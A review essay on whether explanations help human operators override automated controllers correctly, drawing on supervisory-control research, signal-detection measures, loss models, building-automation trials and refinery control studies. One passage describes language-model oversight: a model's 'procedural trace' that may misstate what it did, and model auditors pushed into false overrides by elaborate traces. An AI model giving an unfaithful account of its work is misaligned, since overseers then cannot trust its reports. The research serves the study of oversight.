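# Do operators override automated controllers when given explanations?

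## What would show that an explanation helps an operator override correctly?

In supervisory control, a machine acts on a process while a person watches, adjusts its limits and can take over. Autopilots, chemical plants, heating and cooling systems in large buildings, and some hospital equipment work this way. More recently, people have begun to supervise AI agents in the same way. These are language-model systems that carry out a task by taking many actions themselves, such as running commands.

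An override is a person's decision to stop, change or refuse one particular action of an automated controller, which is a system that chooses actions on a process. In an old-fashioned lift, for example, the doors close by themselves, and an attendant who sees a passenger about to step in presses "door open" to reverse them. The relay that closes the doors is the controller, and pressing the button is the override. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), a workshop report for the US National Research Council, uses this example for the simplest form of supervisory control.

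A lift attendant can see both the doors and the passenger, so he needs no explanation of the controller's actions. In a refinery or a cockpit, the operator usually can't see the reasons for an action, so designers offer an explanation, meaning any information about why the controller acts as it does. They hope the operator will then stop the wrong actions and allow the right ones.

Controllers differ in what happens when the person does nothing. *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* (Sheridan and Nadler, 2006) describes a scale with systems that only suggest actions at the low end. At successively higher levels, the computer acts if the person approves, acts unless the person vetoes within a set time, or acts and reports afterwards. An inattentive operator causes delays when the system only advises, but lets every wrong action through when the system acts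 unless stopped.

When a system advises, the experimenter can ask people for their own decision first and then see whether the advice changes it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts cases this way and notes that nobody can infer reliance when the person and the machine agreed from the start. An operator watching a controller that acts by itself often hasn't made a decision to compare with the controller's. We should therefore be somewhat cautious about applying results from advice studies to such controllers.

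### Why the operator needs help

The classic account, *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), argues that designers who think people are unreliable automate whatever the technology allows, leaving the operator to monitor the machine and do the tasks nobody knew how to automate. Automation makes operators worse at both, because without practice they lose their skills and their sense of what the process is currently doing. Operators who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get that sense. An operator who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time, and needs more skill than usual because the process is behaving abnormally.

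Citing experiments on vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can effectively watch a display on which little happens for only about half an hour. Keeping a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing them. More fundamentally, Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task" if the plant installed the computer because it weighs more variables than a person can, and faster. The operator then cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable, perhaps without a good basis for that judgement.

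Bainbridge was lukewarm about remedies that people would now call explanations. A screen can show the target values, but operators will not watch it if the controller hardly ever fails. The computer could make decisions using methods and a speed that the operator can follow, though this may be technically less efficient. If it doesn't, an operator who disagrees with the computer cannot trace where the disagreement began. Bainbridge also cited an experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

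*Ironies of Automation* is a brief paper that argues from earlier studies and plant experience and presents no new data. But it makes clear that an explanation must reach an operator who is paying attention, in time to act on it, and must take less effort to use than redoing the task.

### Kinds of explanation

A display of mode and limits shows the controller's current goal and how close the controller is to the limit of what it can handle. Operators need this because a good controller compensates for a problem, which makes the problem harder to notice. In February 1985 a China Airlines 747 lost its rightmost engine and began to roll right, and the autopilot countered by rolling left. While looking for the cause with hands off the controls, the pilot saw no indication that the autopilot had reached its limit. The right wing dropped, and the pilot regained control only at 9,500 feet. Sheridan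 and Nadler list the missing indication among the causes, along with fatigue and forgotten training.

Seppelt and Lee built a display of this kind for cars in *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*. Adaptive cruise control keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead, but it can only brake so hard. In simulated traffic, drivers with the display relied on the system more appropriately and disengaged it proactively.

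Other explanations concern a single decision. Feature importance ranks the inputs that most influenced it. A counterfactual describes a change in the inputs that would have led the controller to choose differently. For example, it would have recommended less fluid if the patient's blood pressure had been higher. Some systems show similar past cases from their training data. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, gave intensive-care doctors four explanations on one screen: feature importance, training examples, mortality, and the difference in "Q value", the score a reinforcement-learning system uses to rank its possible actions.

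The most familiar explanations from language models are written reasons. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies one kind, the "procedural trace", which is a model's account of the steps it took. This account may not match what the model did, and it can look rigorous even when the work behind it is unsound.

Some explanations are checkable, meaning that they let the operator test the action against evidence with less effort than redoing the task. A gauge that shows braking demand against the braking limit is checkable because the operator can compare the two at a glance. The sentence "I verified the budget" is checkable only if it comes with the prices.

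### Hits, false overrides and the threshold between them

Every action of the controller is right or wrong, and the operator either accepts or overrides it. That gives four outcomes.

| | Operator accepts | Operator overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **Controller wrong** | Miss | Hit |
| **Controller right** | Correct acceptance | False override |

The hit rate, H, is the share of the controller's wrong actions that the operator overrides. The false override rate, F, is the share of the controller's correct actions that the operator overrides. Research on AI advice describes the same errors as over-reliance and under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice, which occurs at rate 1 − H, and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice, which occurs at rate F.

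One cause of a low H is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. Nagendran and colleagues treat it as both a danger of explainable systems and a reason for building them. But a miss does not prove automation bias. The operator may have looked carefully and been unable to tell that there was a fault, or may have seen the fault and had no means of acting. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) splits oversight into monitoring and intervention, which H measures together. Intervention needs the opportunity, the capability and the resources to stop the system.

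H and F also move together when an operator simply becomes more or less suspicious. Signal detection theory separates that from real skill, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed it as a framework for human oversight. The theory supposes that each action leaves the operator with some impression of wrongness. Wrong actions leave a stronger impression on average, but the two bell curves overlap. The operator overrides whenever the impression passes a threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations:

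d' = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. An operator who overrides right and wrong actions equally often has a d' of zero. The position of the threshold, or criterion, is

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

and a lower c means a greater general readiness to override. These are the formulas that Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, use, though papers differ on which response they count as the "hit", so a sign in one can mean the opposite in another.

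An explanation can shift an operator's threshold without changing sensitivity. Benk and Miller had 290 people judge whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words, with simulated AI help that was right 70% of the time. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity (d') differed significantly between the groups. Compared with unaided participants, the threshold for saying the theme was present dropped by 0.19 when the AI gave a recommendation and by 0.34 when it also gave an explanation. People with more task knowledge had better sensitivity, but the shift was no smaller for them. The size of the effect is weak evidence about control rooms, because the participants were lay people solving a word puzzle and the threshold concerned the theme rather than the AI.

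Chen and colleagues tested five language models that audited another model's restaurant recommendations. The evidence against each wrong recommendation was always visible, and the auditors caught at least 99% of the errors however elaborate the written trace was. But as the trace grew more detailed, the most susceptible model's false override rate rose from 58% to 96%. A test that counted only caught errors would have missed this shift toward overriding. Two of the five models barely reacted to the traces. Labelling each customer review with the restaurant it described sharply reduced false overrides, though some remained. Human overseers may behave quite differently.

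### What the errors cost

Whether a shift is good or bad depends on what each error costs. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, compared people and machines by expected value, from their rates of misses and false alarms, the costs and benefits, and the prior probability of failure. In the same spirit, the expected loss per action under supervisory control is

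L = p(1 − H) · C_miss + (1 − p) · F · C_false + review cost

where p is the share of the controller's actions that are wrong, C_miss is the cost of letting a wrong action through and C_false the cost of overriding a right one. The formula assumes that a correct override repairs the damage. Bainbridge's out-of-practice operator, who may set the process oscillating on taking over, is a reminder that it sometimes will not.

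In a hypothetical plant, the controller performs 10,000 actions, of which 1% are wrong. Each miss adds 50 to the loss, each false override adds 1, and reviewing adds nothing for now. If the operator accepts every action, the loss is 5,000.

| Case | H | F | Total overrides | d' | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.6 | 0.05 | 555 | 1.90 | 2,495 |
| Reassuring explanation | 0.4 | 0.02 | 238 | 1.80 | 3,198 |
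| Explanation that only breeds suspicion | 0.8 | 0.30 | 3,050 | 1.37 | 3,970 |
| Explanation that improves discrimination | 0.8 | 0.05 | 575 | 2.49 | 1,495 |

The useful explanation reduces the loss by 1,000 but only raises the number of overrides from 555 to 575, so a manager who tracked only the override rate would conclude that it had done nothing. An operator who overrides 555 actions at random has the same override rate as the operator without an explanation, but catches only five or six of the hundred wrong actions. This results in a loss of about 5,270, which is more than with no operator at all. Accuracy is equally misleading, because accepting everything is correct 99% of the time, while the operator without an explanation is correct only 94.65% of the time but halves the loss.

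Suspicion can sometimes help. In the table it comes with a fall in d', and the false overrides outweigh the gain. If the operator had kept the original d' of 1.90 and lowered the threshold only until H reached 0.8, F would have risen to about 0.145 and the loss would have been about 2,440, slightly lower than before. With these costs, an override reduces the expected loss whenever the chance that the action is wrong exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2%. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) gives the general rule that the best threshold depends on how common the signal is, how sensitive the detector is and how the costs compare.

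An operator's overrides can also become harmful when the controller improves. Suppose that only 0.1% of actions are wrong and the operator keeps the same H of 0.6 and F of 0.05. The loss is now about 700, against 500 for accepting everything, so the same operator now does more harm than good. This fits a pattern described in *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, a research overview in the psychology magazine In-Mind. When a system is more accurate than the person, the two together often do worse than the system alone. Modelling in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives a compatible result, with a neutral threshold best when person and machine are about equally accurate and a readiness to accept best when the machine is better.

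Reading explanations also takes operators' attention. If the attention spent on each explanation is as harmful as a tenth of a false override, reading 10,000 of them is as harmful as 1,000 false overrides, which eliminates the whole gain from better discrimination.

### Operators who stop taking part

H and F describe an operator who responds to the controller's actions as they occur. The goal is correct intervention, which means overriding the wrong actions and leaving the right ones alone. It is usually contrasted with rubber-stamping, in which the operator approves nearly every action without checking and so lets wrong ones through.

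Operators can also disengage, for example by switching the controller off entirely. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. Sheridan and Hennessy thought this could be efficient, because an operator who does not trust the automation spends so much time checking it that doing the job by hand is quicker. The loss formula leaves this case out because a controller that is off takes no actions to judge, so the benefit lost by switching it off must be counted separately.

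Other operators leave the controller on and stop watching it. This can be sensible when the system is very reliable and little is at stake, as with home heating. Sheridan and Nadler point out that nobody gains by monitoring such a system until it has clearly failed. Operators may also stop watching because they receive too many warnings, most of them unimportant, an effect known as alert fatigue. An unwatched controller and a flawless one look the same in a log because neither is overridden. To tell them apart, researchers have to record whether operators checked the controller, or introduce a fault and see who notices.

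### What each kind of evidence can show

To measure an explanation's effect, a researcher has to compare the same controller with and without the explanation. Comparing an explained controller with no controller mixes the effect of the explanation with the effect of the controller. The researcher also needs to know which of the controller's actions were wrong. The ranking below orders the kinds of study by how much each can reveal about whether explanations improve overriding in real work.

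| Evidence | What researchers can learn | What usually stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Field experiment that varies the explanation | Its effect on people doing their own jobs | Behaviour in rare, serious faults |
| Realistic simulation with experienced operators | H and F, because the researchers plant the faults | Whether people act the same when faults are rare and the harm is real |
| Field records | How often operators override, switch off or ignore a system over months | What the explanation contributed, and often whether an override was right |
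| Simple laboratory task | Whether an explanation moves d' or only the threshold | Whether trained operators respond the same way |
| Questionnaire | What operators believe and prefer | What they do |

Field records are the best evidence if the question is only what operators do from day to day, but they seldom show why. Sheridan and Hennessy describe a study of nuclear plant failures in which reconstructing the decisions in each event took nearly 120 hours, and only four major events were available to study.

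Field experiments are slow because faults are rare. Measuring a hit rate of 0.6 to within ten percentage points either way takes about 90 wrong actions, so a controller that errs 1% of the time has to perform some 9,000 actions for each version of the explanation. Simulators shorten the wait by making faults common, but operators may well be more alert as a result. Errors are even more common in laboratory studies. The simulated AI in Benk and Miller's experiment was wrong 30% of the time. A hit rate measured under those conditions is probably higher than it would be in a control room after months without a fault.

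Questionnaires are the weakest evidence because people are poor at reporting how they use explanations. In Nagendran and colleagues' simulation, doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness on average. Eye-tracking glasses recorded where the doctors looked, and their ratings of the four explanations did not correlate with how much attention they gave each one. With 19 doctors, the study could have missed a modest correlation, but high ratings clearly can't replace a count of the wrong prescriptions the doctors refused.

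## What do building operators do with automatic controls?

Large buildings are a good place to observe people overriding a controller. A wrong setting usually causes discomfort or wastes money rather than endangering lives, so the operator on duty has a fairly large amount of discretion and can put almost any fan, valve or pump under manual control.

### How the controls work

A building automation system is software that runs the heating, cooling and ventilation, and often the lights. Its schedules switch equipment on and off at fixed times. Its setpoints are targets, such as 72°F for an office, and the system moves valves and dampers until the sensor reading is close enough. The target usually has a deadband around it, a range of temperatures in which the system neither heats nor cools.

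A reset changes a setpoint automatically as conditions change. *Cultivating the Next Generation of Analytics Software* (Granderson, Velmurugan and colleagues) describes a common one for the air pressure in a supply duct. The software receives requests from rooms that are short of air and ignores a certain number of them. If any requests remain, it raises the pressure setpoint a little, and otherwise it lowers it, so the fan works only as hard as it needs to. But a "rogue zone", a room that sends requests constantly, can keep the pressure high for every room. One possible cause is a cooling setpoint that is far too low, so lowering the setpoint to help one hot occupant may make the fan work harder for a whole floor.

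Operators can override automatic controls at the equipment or from a screen. Many motors have a switch marked hand, off and auto. The motor follows the software in auto and runs regardless of it in hand. From the screen, an operator can also fix a valve or damper in one position. Many systems use a communication standard called BACnet, in which each output has a ranked list of slots and the equipment follows the highest-ranked slot that contains a value. A manual value normally outranks the program's value. The program keeps calculating, but its value has no effect until someone clears the manual slot.

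A supervisory optimiser is separate software that sits above the building's automation system. It reads data from that system, adds information such as weather forecasts and counts of people in the building, and writes back new start times or setpoints. In the pilots described by Granderson and colleagues, the two systems most commonly exchanged data every five minutes. Granderson and colleagues recommend a regular "heartbeat" signal between the systems, so that the building returns to its ordinary programs if the signal stops. This fallback makes an optimiser easy to abandon, because the building still has heating and cooling without it.

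### How a temporary override becomes permanent

Suppose someone complains on a hot afternoon that their room is too warm. The operator sets the damper for that room to stay fully open, the room cools, and the operator closes the work order. In October the damper is still letting in too much cold air, but a heating coil warms the air before it reaches the room, so the occupant is comfortable and doesn't call. The only sign is a higher energy bill, which the operator may never see. By spring a new operator is on duty who doesn't know the damper isn't under automatic control.

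Nobody in this story has been especially careless. The complaint prompted the override, but nothing prompted its removal.

Some analytics software now looks for overrides left in place. In one field test that Granderson and colleagues report, the supply air was too warm even with a chilled-water valve fully open, and a manual override then held the valve partly closed, which made the problem worse. The software diagnosed the problem and, with an operator's authorisation, released the valve about 19 hours after the override began. Such software can flag any override older than a chosen limit, and Granderson and colleagues recommend that staff have the final say on releasing it.

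Their pilots covered 44 buildings in the United States, Canada and Australia, but they don't report how many overrides the software found, how long these had lasted or how often operators refused to release one. They do report a related count from one site, where the software checked 250 terminal units (the boxes that control the air supply to individual rooms) and found 30 cases of setpoints outside the site's own policy. If each case was a different unit, 12% of the units were affected. Some of these setpoints may have been old responses to complaints, but the count doesn't distinguish them from programming mistakes.

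Energy-saving settings can also go unused across whole organisations. Moezzi, Hammer and colleagues (2014), in *Behavioral strategies to bridge the gap between potential and actual savings*, cite a 2009 inspection of 55 US Department of Energy facilities. At 35, nobody was using setbacks, which reduce heating and cooling outside working hours. Setbacks were available at 20 of these, and at the other 15 the equipment no longer worked or nobody had enabled it. Moezzi and colleagues estimate that setbacks would have cut those buildings' total energy use by about 6%.

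### Why complaints win

Moezzi and colleagues interviewed operators and other building professionals in California and studied four office buildings in detail. All four performed relatively well, so they are not a representative sample. Complaints dominated the operators' work. The crew of one large office said a good building "has no complaints". Most of the operators did not regularly see an energy bill.

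Operators also acted before anyone complained. In two of the four buildings they had narrowed the deadband, for example to 73°F plus or minus 1.5 degrees instead of 70 to 75°F. Moezzi and colleagues cite studies estimating that each degree of setpoint change alters heating and cooling energy use by roughly 10%. On one university campus, managers ordered a 10°F deadband but dropped the plan after widespread protest from the operators.

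Operators have good reason to override a controller on very slight evidence, even if the building as a whole loses by it. They have to deal with the angry occupant when the controller leaves a room uncomfortable, but someone else pays for the energy when they override a controller that was right. Explaining why the controller is holding a room at 75°F doesn't change who handles the complaint or who pays for the energy.

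A complaint is also weak evidence that the controller is wrong. In survey data from 101 California buildings, about a third of occupants were dissatisfied with the temperature. Of these, 55% said they were often too hot in summer and 54% said they were often too cold. An operator who turns up the cooling for one person may well make someone else less comfortable.

Some operators made the opposite mistake and trusted the controller too readily. In a local government building, the operator responded to complaints by checking the screen: "if we see everything is green, then it's okay". That is reasonable if the sensors are right, but a faulty sensor can leave the screen green when the room is cold. Interviewees described other buildings where staff managed the person complaining while a serious fault went undiagnosed for months or years. At the large office, the crew sometimes took a portable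 temperature logger to the room, partly to show the occupant that they were responding, but also because it was an easy check that didn't depend on the controller's own sensor.

### Switching the whole system off

Toronto finished refitting 89 ice arenas in 2007 and spent about $3.3 million on building automation for them. The Toronto Auditor General's *Review of the Energy Retrofit Program at Community Centres and Arenas* (2012) found that staff had partly or entirely bypassed the automation at some facilities. The public had complained of dim lighting, poor heating and bad ice, and staff reported losing revenue when equipment malfunctions forced them to cancel events. Staff couldn't fix many of the faults or get enough help, so they disabled the automation to get steadier conditions. At many facilities, up to 30% of staff left each year, and their replacements weren't getting the training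 they needed.

Disabling automated functions is disengagement, but it may have been the right decision. In many cases nobody had connected new equipment to the automation system. An operator who can't repair such a controller gains little by judging its actions one at a time. The auditors didn't record how many of the disabled functions had been working properly.

The audit's best-known finding is that Ted Reeve Arena saved $6,400 a year against a projected $33,645. The auditors did not connect this shortfall to the disabled automation, and they warned that the arena might not be typical. Parsons (2012), in *Comment*, a column in a Canadian engineering magazine, presents the two facts together and adds outside support from an engineer who checks building systems for a living. He said that he often finds the automation switched off because operators are desperate to stop complaints.

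The City of Toronto's *Status Update on Building Automation Systems in Arenas* (2012) reports that seven months after the audit, 34 of 57 surveyed arenas had fully working automation and 23 (40%) had some features disabled. These are counts of arenas, so they don't show how many separate overrides there were or how many were mistakes. The city also calculated that the arenas project had saved $1,405,624, exceeding its target of $1,238,325. But the project included insulation and new lighting, so the total doesn't show how much the disabled controls cost in lost savings.

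### Operators and optimisers

The US General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings, has tested newer software that takes over some of the operator's decisions. Pachuta, Dean and colleagues (2022), in *Field Validation of a Building Operating System Platform*, studied Nantum, an optimiser designed to choose when the ventilation fans started in the morning and to slow them at lunchtime and in the evening as people left. The pandemic disrupted much of the test at the four sites because federal rules required longer fan hours. Nantum controlled the morning start for only a few months at two sites, and the researchers had to model the savings instead of measuring them. They estimated savings of 5% and 11% of total energy use at the two Texas buildings.

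In focus groups, 20 of 21 staff said they would keep using the software's dashboard, but only 10 of 21 would keep the automatic control. The answers depended largely on the person's job. One participant would accept automatic control in general but not in a building with a laboratory, where a wrong temperature could ruin an experiment. Pachuta and colleagues note that operators' reluctance to hand over control is a typical problem with such software, in both private and federal buildings. GSA had looked for sites where staff were willing to take part, so staff in other buildings may be less receptive. GSA's *EMIS with Automated System Optimization* (2022), the short public summary of the trial, gives the figure for the dashboard but not the one for automatic control.

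Those were stated preferences, but operators at a courthouse in Las Vegas acted on theirs. GSA's *GEB Software with Supervisory Control* (2026) describes a trial there of the same company's software, this time also used to reduce electricity demand at peak hours. Early on, the software set the duct pressure too low, people complained that the air was muggy, and staff correctly overrode it. The project team eventually solved the problem. The building used 4.3% less energy than before, but calls about hot and cold rooms increased, and in the end the maintenance team asked for the software to be disabled.

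GSA calls the Las Vegas staff an engaged team, and they liked the morning start feature and the trend graphs, which helped reveal pumps that were running too much. They could have switched off single functions or tightened the pressure limits, but they removed the whole system, apparently because the occupants' discomfort outweighed a 4% saving.

*Operator-in-the-Loop Grid-Interactive Efficient Building Evaluation* (Myer, 2025) describes a trial in Newark, New Jersey, of software that sent operators advice but controlled nothing. Some messages warned that the building was about to set a new monthly peak in electricity use, which staff could prevent only by cutting the load within 15 minutes. Staff received 29 of these alerts and acted on none in time. Some were false alarms, probably caused by poor power quality at a nearby substation, and at least one came late at night when the building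 was closed. After about 90 days, the staff had the peak alerts turned off. They also asked to stop the air-quality alerts, which sometimes came in the middle of the night or within minutes of each other.

The same staff met all 14 of the load reductions that the company announced the day before and again that morning. They already knew most of the measures from another programme. This wasn't a controlled comparison, since the urgent alerts were also more frequent and less reliable. Still, it seems that the staff lacked time and that a longer explanation in each alert would have left them with less.

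All five staff members in Myer's focus group preferred keeping the operator in the loop to full or partial automation. Under that arrangement, the 15-minute alerts would have received no response. Myer concluded that GSA should not rely on operators for this task.

### Do operators need explanations before they accept a controller?

People who install automatic controls often say that explaining them helps build trust. Granderson and colleagues write that the keys to building trust are starting slowly, communicating how the control strategies work, and giving clear recommendations that staff can authorise before they take effect. This is sensible advice, and they report that maintenance teams were receptive. But the advice combines explanation with gradual introduction and a right of veto, and the pilots had no comparison group that went without the explanation, so they can't show which part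 mattered.

The Las Vegas trial is some evidence that explanation isn't enough. To respond to high demand, the software followed a fixed sequence that the project team had designed. It cooled the building in advance, raised the supply air temperature in two stages, and then slowed the fans. An operator could in principle have known each step and the reason for it, but the rooms were still uncomfortable.

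Explanations might do more good where the controller's reason is plainly bad. One participant in the study by Pachuta and colleagues complained that the software slowed the fans at midday because six people had left a building that held only 30. A message giving the head counts would let an operator see the mistake quickly, whereas "occupancy has fallen by 20%" would make the change look reasonable.

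Clark and Renz, engineers at the US Army Corps of Engineers, propose displays that would make such reasons visible in *A Situation Awareness Framework for Designing Effective Interfaces for Smart Buildings*. They argue that building screens have become cluttered. Over successive generations of displays for one type of air-handling unit, the number of data items grew two- to threefold while the equipment hardly changed. They want screens to mark every active override and to show both a setpoint's value and its "control intent", meaning what is driving the setpoint and which limits apply. For the duct pressure described earlier, such a screen might name the rooms that need more air. The new operator would also learn about last summer's damper, which may be more useful.

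Clark and Renz apply their rules to a refitted chilled-water plant, a new building with several connected systems, and a dashboard for a whole portfolio of buildings. They describe what a user could learn from each screen. Their argument that the displays reduce mental load is fairly good, but it rests on the design alone. They did not time any operators, introduce any faults or count any overrides, and they leave tests of fault detection and workload to future work.

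Researchers have built heating and cooling controllers that explain their choices, but have mostly tested them in simulation, with no operator making decisions. There seems to be no field trial that measured how often building operators overrode the same controller with and without explanations.

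## Why do plant operators switch off advanced control?

Operators in refineries and chemical plants also override their automation, which is called advanced process control. This software is harder to follow than a building's automation. It moves many valves at once and deliberately runs the plant close to its limits. The operator on shift can usually switch it off at any time.

### How model predictive control works

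An ordinary control loop moves one valve to hold one measurement at its target. Model predictive control, the standard method of advanced process control, coordinates many such loops. Engineers sort the plant's variables into handles that the controller may move, such as the flow of steam to a column, and results that it must keep within limits, such as a pressure or the purity of a product. They then move the handles in steps and record how much each result changes and after how long. These responses form a grid of small models, one for each handle's effect on each result it influences.

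About once a minute, the controller predicts where every result will go if it doesn't move any handles. It then calculates the most profitable operating point within all the limits and moves several handles together toward it.

A plant is usually most profitable when it runs at a limit, and steady control lets it run close to one. In *Switching off*, Boder compares this to cruise control. On a road with a 70 mph limit, a driver whose speed barely varies can set 69 mph, but one whose speed wanders by 5 mph has to aim for 65.

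Because the controller accounts for many things at once, a correct move can look wrong. Suppose the liquid leaving the bottom of a distillation column contains too much light material. An operator working by hand would add heat to boil it off. But the controller may predict that more heat would flood the column, with rising vapour holding up the liquid coming down, so it cuts the feed instead. An operator whose job is to keep production up may well take this for a mistake. On a day when the column is far from flooding, the same controller would add heat. Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* explains that a controller can behave quite differently when a different set of limits becomes active.

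Operators can't judge a controller's move by whether it looks strange, because some strange moves are mistakes. In *A Testbed for Studying the Interactions between Model Predictive Control and Human Operators*, Ranjan and Kaisare point out that the controller's moves can be completely inappropriate after a failure or disturbance, and that the operator then has to override them.

### Overrides that leave the controller on

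Operators can also override the controller without switching it off, by narrowing the limits within which it may work, which engineers call clamping. Boder, a consultant with 39 years in the field, says clamping is the most common problem he has seen with these controllers.

His simplest example is a distillation column with two adjustable variables, the temperature at the top and the flow to the reboiler, which heats the bottom. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the engineers allow a top temperature of 90 to 100°C and a reboiler flow of 20 to 30 tonnes an hour, and that today's most profitable point is 92°C and 28 tonnes an hour. After a bad night at low temperature, one operator raises the lower temperature limit to 95°C. Another dislikes large swings in flow and allows only 23 to 26 tonnes an hour. A third lowers the upper temperature limit to 97°C after a complaint from the laboratory.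 The controller can now move only within a range of 2°C by 3 tonnes an hour, 6% of the original area, and the most profitable point lies outside it.

The control screen still shows the controller as "on". Each operator had a reason for the change, but nothing prompted anyone to undo it, as with the forgotten damper in a building.

At an oil refinery, Boder investigated an optimiser that coordinated several predictive controllers on a catalytic cracker, a unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products. Operators had switched the optimiser off and left it off for quite a while. He found that over time they had clamped most of the limits on flows, temperatures and pressures, and many of the limits on product quality and safety, which left the optimiser almost nothing to adjust. Boder remarks that operators sometimes don't realise their own changes are stopping a controller from working.

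Clamping is hard to measure as a form of overriding. An operator who clamps a limit rules out a class of moves in advance, so the controller never attempts them. A researcher counting correct and false overrides would miss the clamp, because there is no rejected action to classify as right or wrong.

Most plants leave the limits open, but a few prevent clamping by locking most of them, so that operators can change only the essential ones or switch the controller off. A dissatisfied operator then has to do something visible, which forces the engineers to deal with the problem. But locking also stops good operators from adjusting those limits as conditions change.

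### How often the controllers run

The best-known figures for the share of time that advanced controllers run are old. Oil & Gas Journal reports averages of 86% from a Shell survey and 77% from a study of ethylene plants by Solomon, a benchmarking firm. A controller that runs 77% of the time is off for about 84 days a year.

Neither number measures how often operators were right to switch the controller off. It may be off because an instrument has failed or because the plant is starting up. Some companies switch it off so that operators can practise. But a controller with clamped limits counts as running even if it achieves nothing. Oil & Gas Journal describes both disabled controllers and clamped ("pinched") limits as common, and warns against judging a controller by its running time and operators' comments alone.

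The same article estimates what happens to controllers after installation. About 25% fail within months, and another 40% fail within about three years because they get too little support and nobody monitors them. A further 25% have good support but no monitoring, and keep running with reduced benefits. Only the remaining 10%, which have both, deliver more over time. These figures can't be treated as precise, since the second part of the article presents a software product for monitoring controllers, but the general decline agrees with Boder's experience.

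### Which reasons could an explanation remove?

Boder lists about a dozen reasons why operators switch off advanced control. He gives no counts, so the list doesn't show which reasons are most common. It does help distinguish cases where the operator has misjudged a good controller from cases where the controller is at fault.

| Reason for switching off | Where the fault lies | What an explanation could do |
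|---|---|---|
| Operator doesn't understand a correct move | Operator's knowledge | Show the limit or prediction behind the move |
| Earlier shifts clamped the limits | Operators' settings | Show which limits are tight and who changed them |
| Operator prefers to run the unit by hand | Neither, or the operator's habits | Probably little |
| An important limit is missing | Controller | Reveal the gap, which an engineer must fill |
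| The model has drifted from the real process | Controller | Show predictions diverging from measurements |
| Tuning or profit calculation is wrong | Controller | Perhaps reveal the fault, but not repair it |

Explanations are most likely to help with the first reason. Forbes and colleagues, whose work Ranjan and Kaisare summarise, found that operators commonly returned to manual control because the controller's move differed from the one they would have made or because they didn't understand it. Boder recommends training for this, both at the control panel and in a classroom with a simulator. He has visited sites where an operator came back from a long break to find an unfamiliar controller running, had never been trained on it, and quite reasonably switched it off.

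When the controller is at fault, switching it off may be a correct override, and an explanation that persuaded the operator to leave it on would do harm. The controller's model can become inaccurate when a heat exchanger gets dirty or the plant runs at a lower rate than it did when the engineers tested it. If the market changes and the company wants to minimise costs, a controller tuned to maximise production may also perform badly, because the plant then runs against different limits.

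An operator can rarely repair such faults. A large controller contains hundreds of models, and according to Oil & Gas Journal an engineer may need days or weeks to find the bad one, but the operator has to act within the shift. An explanation might still help by showing which part of the controller is failing, since operators tend to switch off the whole controller rather than isolate the problem. An operator who knew that one analyser was faulty could remove that variable, if it wasn't critical, and keep the rest running. Boder thinks smaller controllers would help for the same reason.

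Some engineers think operators have a duty to switch off a controller whose behavior is unexplained. Brian Ashcraft, an engineer at the chemical company Dow, said in Chemical Processing's *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control* that if nobody can explain what they are seeing, "the operator is obligated to turn it off". This rule makes sense if the operator's main concern is safety and manual control is safe, but it guarantees false overrides whenever a correct move is hard to explain.

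Vendors have begun to offer AI advisers that answer operators' questions about a controller. AspenTech, a maker of control software, designed its adviser to simulate possible changes from the controller's current state and rank them, so that each option can be traced to its simulation. Heiko Claussen, the company's chief technologist for AI, said that a language model alone would just make up an explanation of the controller. An operator could at least check a simulated result against the plant. But when Dow's specialists tried the adviser on a couple of controllers, they felt it gave little insight beyond the existing screens. Dow had not given it to operators, so the trial did not test whether it affects overrides.

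### What operators did with explanations

Researchers have been trying to design better screens for these controllers for more than twenty years. In *The MPC elucidator*, Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues (2002) analysed operators' work and concluded that the usual displays, which spread tables of numbers over several pages, did not support monitoring or diagnosis well. They designed a graphical display to make the controller easier to understand and adjust. This was a design case study, and the results they summarise cover complexity and understanding but not override rates.

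Ranjan and Kaisare built a simulated plant where researchers could count overrides. It has two reactors and a separator, and a predictive controller sets the target temperatures for ordinary control loops. Researchers can introduce faults and record every keystroke and mouse click. The simulator would be a good way to compare two explanations, but their summary describes the equipment and gives no override rates either. The screen explains the controller's actions in a table, the format that Guerlain and colleagues had criticised.

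*Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models* (Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), part of the European project EXPLAIN, presented explanations of software forecasts to eight operators from a copper mine and six from a paper-pulp plant in Sweden. At the mine, the software forecast how much copper would be recovered by flotation, which separates minerals from crushed rock. At the pulp plant, it forecast the Kappa number, which measures how much lignin, the substance that binds wood fibres, remains in the pulp. A dashboard ranked the sensors by their influence on the forecast and showed which moments in the recent data had mattered.

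The researchers then covered the forecast with paper and asked the operators to predict it from the explanations. Only two of seven operators in the pulp process and two of six in flotation relied on the explanations (these group sizes don't quite match the number of people who took part). The others looked at the sensors they normally use. The four who used the explanations had earlier shown a better understanding of them.

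This is weaker evidence against explanations than it first appears. Predicting copper recovery is familiar work for operators, so they have no obvious reason to use a new method. The task was meant to test whether they understood the model, but they could do well by relying on their knowledge of the mine. Brorsson and colleagues recognise this problem. They also found that all eight mine operators struggled to find the right information, partly because the screen lacked sensors they normally consult.

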